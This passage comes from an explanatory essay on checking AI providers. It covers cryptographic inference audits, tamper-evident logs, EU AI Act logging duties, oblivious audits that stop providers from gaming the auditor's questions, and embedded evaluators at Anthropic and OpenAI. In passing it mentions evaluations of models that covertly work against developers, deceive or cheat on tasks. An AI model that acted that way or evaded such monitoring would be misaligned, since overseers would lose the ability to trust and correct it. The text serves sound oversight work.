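For other models, the auditor flagged as few as 1.3% of the compressed requests. Low rates are enough to catch a cheating provider if the auditor checks many requests. Guo and colleagues propose about 3,000 audits a day, and a provider fails if four or more are flagged. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor flags only 1% of those. The auditor would then flag three requests a day on average, and the provider would have about a 35% chance of failing each day. If it cheated for 30 days, its chance of passing every day would be about two in a million. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million.

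Saving and hashing the scores slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. The recomputation took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, so 3,000 audits take as much time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. A company that handles a billion requests a day would hardly notice this, but a small one would, because the number of audits needed depends on how often the provider cheats, not on how many customers it has.

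Guo and colleagues say that IMMACULATE works "without trusted hardware", but their prototype does the recomputation inside an Intel enclave, so for now the auditor has to trust Intel. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave but would take more computation. Since the proof also covers the number of tokens, it could expose overbilling for reasoning that customers never see.

The system is designed to catch providers that cheat to save money, on the assumption that they cheat on at least 10% of requests. Anthropic's silent safeguard on Claude Fable 5 would have affected about 0.03% of requests. Even if the auditor recognised every affected request, 3,000 random audits a day would include four or more of them on only about one day in 75. The published protocol also treats the user's request as the model's only input, so a service with a hidden system prompt would have to commit to that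 prompt too.

### What a log should contain

A proof can show that the provider followed its declared procedure, but an expert investigating one answer also needs to know what that procedure was. Sun and colleagues propose a secure logging layer for AI services, separate from the layers that run the model and report to users.

Suppose the chatbot failed to mention naproxen, and the patient on warfarin took it, had a stomach bleed, and sued. The hospital blames the provider's model, and the provider blames the hospital's prompt. The log for that answer might contain the following entries, along with the conversation or its hash.

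| Field | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the weights file | The hospital got the model named in its contract |
| System prompt hashes | One for the provider's prompt and one for the hospital's | The hospital's prompt contained the rule about stocked medicines |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, 400-token limit, no steering vector or added weights | The answer was 120 tokens long, so the limit didn't cut off a warning |
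| Retrieved documents | The ibuprofen leaflet and its version number | The model never received the warfarin leaflet |
| Tool calls | A stock search that returned ibuprofen but not naproxen | The model could tell which drugs the rule excluded |
| Classifier and routing events | Classifier ran without a flag, no rerouting, no filter edits | No safeguard or cheaper model changed the answer |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 | The hospital had added the rule in January |
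| Signatures | The provider's and the hospital's | Neither can alter the entry later without detection |

This leaves two possible causes, the rule and the missing leaflet. The expert can rerun the request without the rule, then with the rule and the warfarin leaflet. If naproxen appears only without the rule, the rule caused the omission. If inference is repeatable, one run of each version is enough. Otherwise the expert has to run each version many times and compare how often naproxen appears.

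The log should record "no flag" explicitly, because a blank could also mean that nobody looked. To make deletions detectable, each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

hash of this entry = Hash(this entry + hash of the previous entry)

If each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, removing an entry breaks the chain. The provider could still rebuild the whole chain undetected, unless it regularly deposits the latest hash with someone outside the company.

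A provider can also sign a false entry. Song objects that a signed receipt comes from the party users suspect of cheating. Logs are much stronger evidence when an enclave writes them or an auditor spot-checks them.

Ordinary commercial logs record less than this. According to noze, Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts models from several companies, doesn't log requests unless the customer turns logging on. The log then records the request and the answer, but the customer can't tell from it which weights produced the answer.

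Even an accurate version number may be too vague to show which file ran. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined a case in which honest attempts to rebuild a compressed model produced three different files, none of which matched the published one, because nobody had recorded the software environment. The log should therefore identify the exact file.

### Fixed versions and their retirement

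Some providers offer *fixed versions* of a model, usually with a date in the name, alongside general names that they switch to newer models. A hospital that tests a fixed version in March can expect the same weights in June, and a researcher can repeat an experiment. But the provider may still change the classifiers, hidden instructions or serving software, so the log needs separate fields for them.

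Providers eventually retire old versions, and requests to them fail. Anthropic released one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and withdrew it from its API a year later. In England, a patient usually has three years to bring a claim for medical negligence, so by the time an expert examined the answer, nobody outside the company might be able to run the model recorded in the log.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise makes later reconstruction possible but doesn't give an expert the right to use the weights. Storing the files costs little, since a model with 400 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model also requires the old software and suitable chips. A hospital could ask for its contract to include access to retired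 versions, at least until the deadline for claims has passed.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI in products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

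The Act doesn't list most of the fields in the table. It specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Logs for those systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that a log without prompt hashes or routing events meets the requirement. Six months is also short for the injured patient, who might not consult a lawyer until after the log has been deleted.

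The logging duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The hospital's chatbot would fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If it isn't high-risk, the duties don't apply to it.

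### Objections to keeping records

Patients tell chatbots things they wouldn't want anyone to store. Some providers promise business customers that they will keep no data, but customers can't easily check this. Kang (2026) reports in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that OpenRouter removed 125 services from its list for requests that must not be stored, after an investigation found evidence of privacy failures at several providers.

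Hashes can reduce the conflict between privacy and logging. A hospital, for example, can keep the conversation while the provider keeps only a hash of the text combined with a random number. In a dispute, the hospital produces the text, and checking it against the provider's hash shows whether anyone has edited it. If the patient asks for deletion, the hospital erases the text and the random number, and the remaining hash is practically useless. The provider still has to see the question to answer it, so unless the model runs in an enclave, the patient must trust the provider not to keep a copy.

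Storage is a smaller problem for basic logs, which might need a few kilobytes per answer, than for IMMACULATE, which needs up to about a kilobyte per token. At that rate, a million answers a day with 5,000 tokens of reasoning each would add about five terabytes daily, although the provider can delete the data after the deadline for requesting an audit.

Detailed logs could also help attackers probe the classifiers, and a store of complete conversations is valuable to thieves. The provider can publish hashes of the sensitive fields instead of their contents and show the contents to a court or auditor, but ordinary users can then check less.

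The most basic objection to proofs and logs is that a perfect record of a biased process doesn't make its answer right. DeepSeek, for example, could provide a valid proof of what ran even when the output was a patriotic slogan. A log helps most when somebody already suspects the answer, and a patient who took naproxen and came to no harm would have no reason to ask for the log.

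## What auditors can see, and what that does for users

An auditor can look for hidden controls before they harm anyone, and may see records that providers don't show to users. If a trustworthy auditor confirmed that the hospital's chatbot had no hidden rule about naproxen, the patient on warfarin would have one less reason to worry. The reliability of that confirmation depends on what the provider let the auditor see, and on whether the chatbot answered the auditor the way it answers everyone else.

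### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read answers, like any customer. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal workings. Some auditors also get documents, logs and interviews with staff, which cover what the provider does outside the model itself.

| Hidden control | What black-box access can reveal | What white-box access can reveal | What documents, logs and staff can reveal |
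|---|---|---|---|
| Training that slants answers | The slant, if the auditor asks about the right subject | The same, without the service's filters in the way | What the company rewarded, and why |
| System prompt | That it exists, and sometimes its text | Nothing | The full text of every version |
| Routing or model substitution | Frequent swaps between clearly different models | A trusted copy to compare answers with | Which model answered each request |
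| Silent weakening of flagged requests | Poor answers with no clear cause | Little, unless the provider also hands over its steering vectors or added weights | How often it happens, and to whom |
| Reasoning summaries | Only the summary | The full reasoning on new requests | The summarising model's instructions |

An auditor with white-box access to the hospital's model could study it for months and never find the rule about stocked medicines, because the rule is in a text file, not in the weights. With the file, the auditor would find the rule in minutes, but would still need to test how much it changes the answers.

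Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on its model. Testers who see only the finished model, shortly before release, miss those procedures and controls. Apollo is mainly worried about models escaping their developers' control, but its argument also applies to Anthropic's silent safeguard on Claude Fable 5. An outside tester would have needed thousands of requests to detect the safeguard, while the engineers who built it could have told an auditor how often it fired and how many harmless requests it caught.

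Some evaluators have already seen much more than customers do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, with the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies also decided which of that information METR could publish.

### Answering the auditor differently

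A provider that knows who the auditor is can prepare for the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search the library for scam ads, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. The hospital's provider could similarly recognise an auditor's account and drop the rule about stocked medicines from the prompt whenever that account asked a question.

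Godinot and colleagues' protocol, published in August 2026, keeps the provider from knowing which questions count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, similar to a hash, that commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor picks some of the questions at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
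4. The auditor scores the retrieved answers.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*. Suppose the provider's database holds the numbers 7, 4 and 9, and the auditor wants the second. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the matching database entry and adds up the results, all without decrypting anything. The auditor decrypts the total, (0 × 7) + (1 × 4) + (0 × 9) = 4. The provider used every entry in the same way, so it can't tell which one the auditor wanted. A retrieval from a 128-megabyte database takes about 0.03 seconds. The auditor gets no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a provider that wants to keep its model private.

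Suppose the auditor asks about painkillers, and the rule makes the chatbot omit naproxen from half of its answers. If the provider knows the auditor's 100 questions, it can repair the 50 bad answers and get a perfect score. If those questions are hidden in a set of 1,000 similar ones, repairing 50 bad answers will fix only about five of the answers to the auditor's questions, and the auditor will still see about 45 omissions. The chance of fixing more than ten of them is less than 1%. To be sure of a perfect score, the provider would have to repair all 500 bad answers.

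For a chatbot, however, repairing 500 answers may be as easy as repairing 50, because the provider can delete the rule before answering the questions and restore it afterwards. To detect this, the protocol includes a few *canaries*, questions whose usual answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from asking them through an ordinary account. If half of the answers have changed, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five canaries is affected (1 − 0.5⁵), as long as the provider can't recognise the canaries. Since a chatbot's answers vary anyway, the auditor would have to ask each canary several times beforehand to learn its usual answers.

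### What the protocol guarantees

Godinot and colleagues worked out their guarantees for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They measure the gap between two groups' approval rates, and a provider passes if the gap is within a set tolerance. A provider that knows the questions must alter at least this many answers to pass:

(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the audit

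With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, hiding one percentage point of unfairness takes only two altered answers.

When the real questions are hidden, the provider faces bad luck as well. The auditor's random selection may show a larger gap than the full set does, so a provider that wants to pass reliably has to reduce the gap to well below the tolerance. To pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to alter

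(gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the full set

where margin = √(2 × ln(4/δ) / size of the smaller group in the audit)

For example, suppose the gap is six points, the tolerance is five, and the two groups are the same size. If the provider knows the 10,000 audit questions, it can pass by altering 50 answers, or 0.5%. If the auditor hides them among 100,000 questions, the provider has to alter about 2,600 answers, or 2.6%, to have a 95% chance of passing. With 50 canaries that the provider can't recognise, the auditor has a 22% chance of catching the manipulation in the first case and a 73% chance in the second.

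This second formula gives a sufficient number, so a provider may succeed with less. In the example, a provider that accepted roughly even odds of passing could alter about 500 answers, again 0.5%, and the canaries would be no more likely to detect it than in an ordinary audit.

The researchers also simulated providers that tried to hide half of their unfairness. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, with race as the protected characteristic, an audit with 50 canaries detected the manipulation 90% of the time, compared with 68% for an ordinary audit. For a hate speech detector that treated languages differently, the figures were 2.8% and 1.5%. The provider had few answers to alter in that case, because the smaller language group made up about 8% of the questions and the gap was under one point.

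The protocol assumes that a regulator can make the provider take part, and that the agreed questions resemble real use. The provider sees all of these questions, so it can behave well on them and badly on all others.

### Testing models against their own rules

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the answers by. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used the rules that companies publish for their own models. They took 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had GPT-4.1 generate test questions, and kept 20 for each rule. They put the questions to 16 models from six companies and had other models judge whether each answer followed the rule.

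The audit's main measure uses a company's own model as the judge, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy that company's rules by its own judgement. Answers from Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on OpenAI's rules about political manipulation and regulated advice, which includes medical advice.

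These scores don't measure how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce both good and bad answers. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, so Google's score is poor evidence that it broke a promise about Gemini. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

Some apparent failures came from the wording of the rules. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm requires the model to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant, although CPR could have saved the person's life. Auditors therefore have to read the failures, as well as count them, to tell which ones came from the wording of a rule.

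Anyone with API access can run a test like this without the provider handing over anything. But the test will reveal a hidden rule only if that rule makes the model break a published one. Testing through the API would also miss anything the hospital had added to its own prompt.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

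Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

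| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

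Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

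OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the assessors' access falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

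Most of this work concerns catastrophic risk, not whether providers covertly shape the answers users get. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to examine how ChatGPT routes a patient's question or whether advertising affects the reply. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest work to this, because a good test for manipulation could catch a model that slants its answers. But Transluce has six weeks, and it is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests. METR's team at Anthropic could presumably ask about silent interventions, although METR describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents.

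The right to publish also matters less if readers can't see the evidence. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this report Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

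When a committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to the committee that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Members of Parliament therefore could not easily check METR's work, much as users cannot easily check a provider's.

### The EU AI Act and the White House accord

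Under the EU's AI Act, some deployers get information without an audit. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and how to interpret its output and logs. The article doesn't mention system prompts or silent interventions, though a deployer could argue that a rule weakening certain answers is a limitation. EU lawmakers postponed this duty, like the logging duties, to December 2027 or August 2028.

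If an employer or lender relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers a different chapter. But the rules that define these high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

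A rejected job applicant would get this explanation from the employer, who can explain a provider's intervention only if they know about it. The patient on warfarin probably wouldn't get one. Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, and a chatbot's advice isn't a decision by the hospital.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge leaves open what the auditors will examine, and OpenAI already presents its four assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

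### Whether an audit can replace the user's check

An auditor can check provenance when the patient can't, but the result covers a period, not a single answer. Suppose an auditor with complete logs examines 300 randomly chosen answers from March and finds no silent intervention. The auditor can be 95% confident that the provider silently intervened in fewer than about 1% of that month's answers, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case in the sample (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). If the chatbot gave 10,000 answers in March, up to about 100 could still have been altered, and all of them could have been about painkillers.

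That result would help the hospital decide whether to keep the chatbot, but would hardly tell the patient whether to take naproxen. An auditor could get a more useful figure for the patient by sampling only questions about painkillers, but that figure might no longer apply if the provider changed the prompt in April. To find out what happened to a particular answer, someone has to look up its log entry.

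A chatbot that passes an audit for hidden controls can still omit naproxen from an answer. The auditor could usefully measure how often this happens, but even at a low rate, some patients will get a dangerous answer.

The provider also has to make claims that an auditor can test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, was discussing the risk of losing control of AI. Claims about hidden shaping could be much easier to test. For example, an auditor with reliable logs could check the claim "We silently altered no answers in March."

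Users who rely on an audit also need to judge the auditor. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant free model access from the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job. An undated post from before the October arrangement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

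Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. Gyges points out that METR's authority at Anthropic, by contrast, lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.
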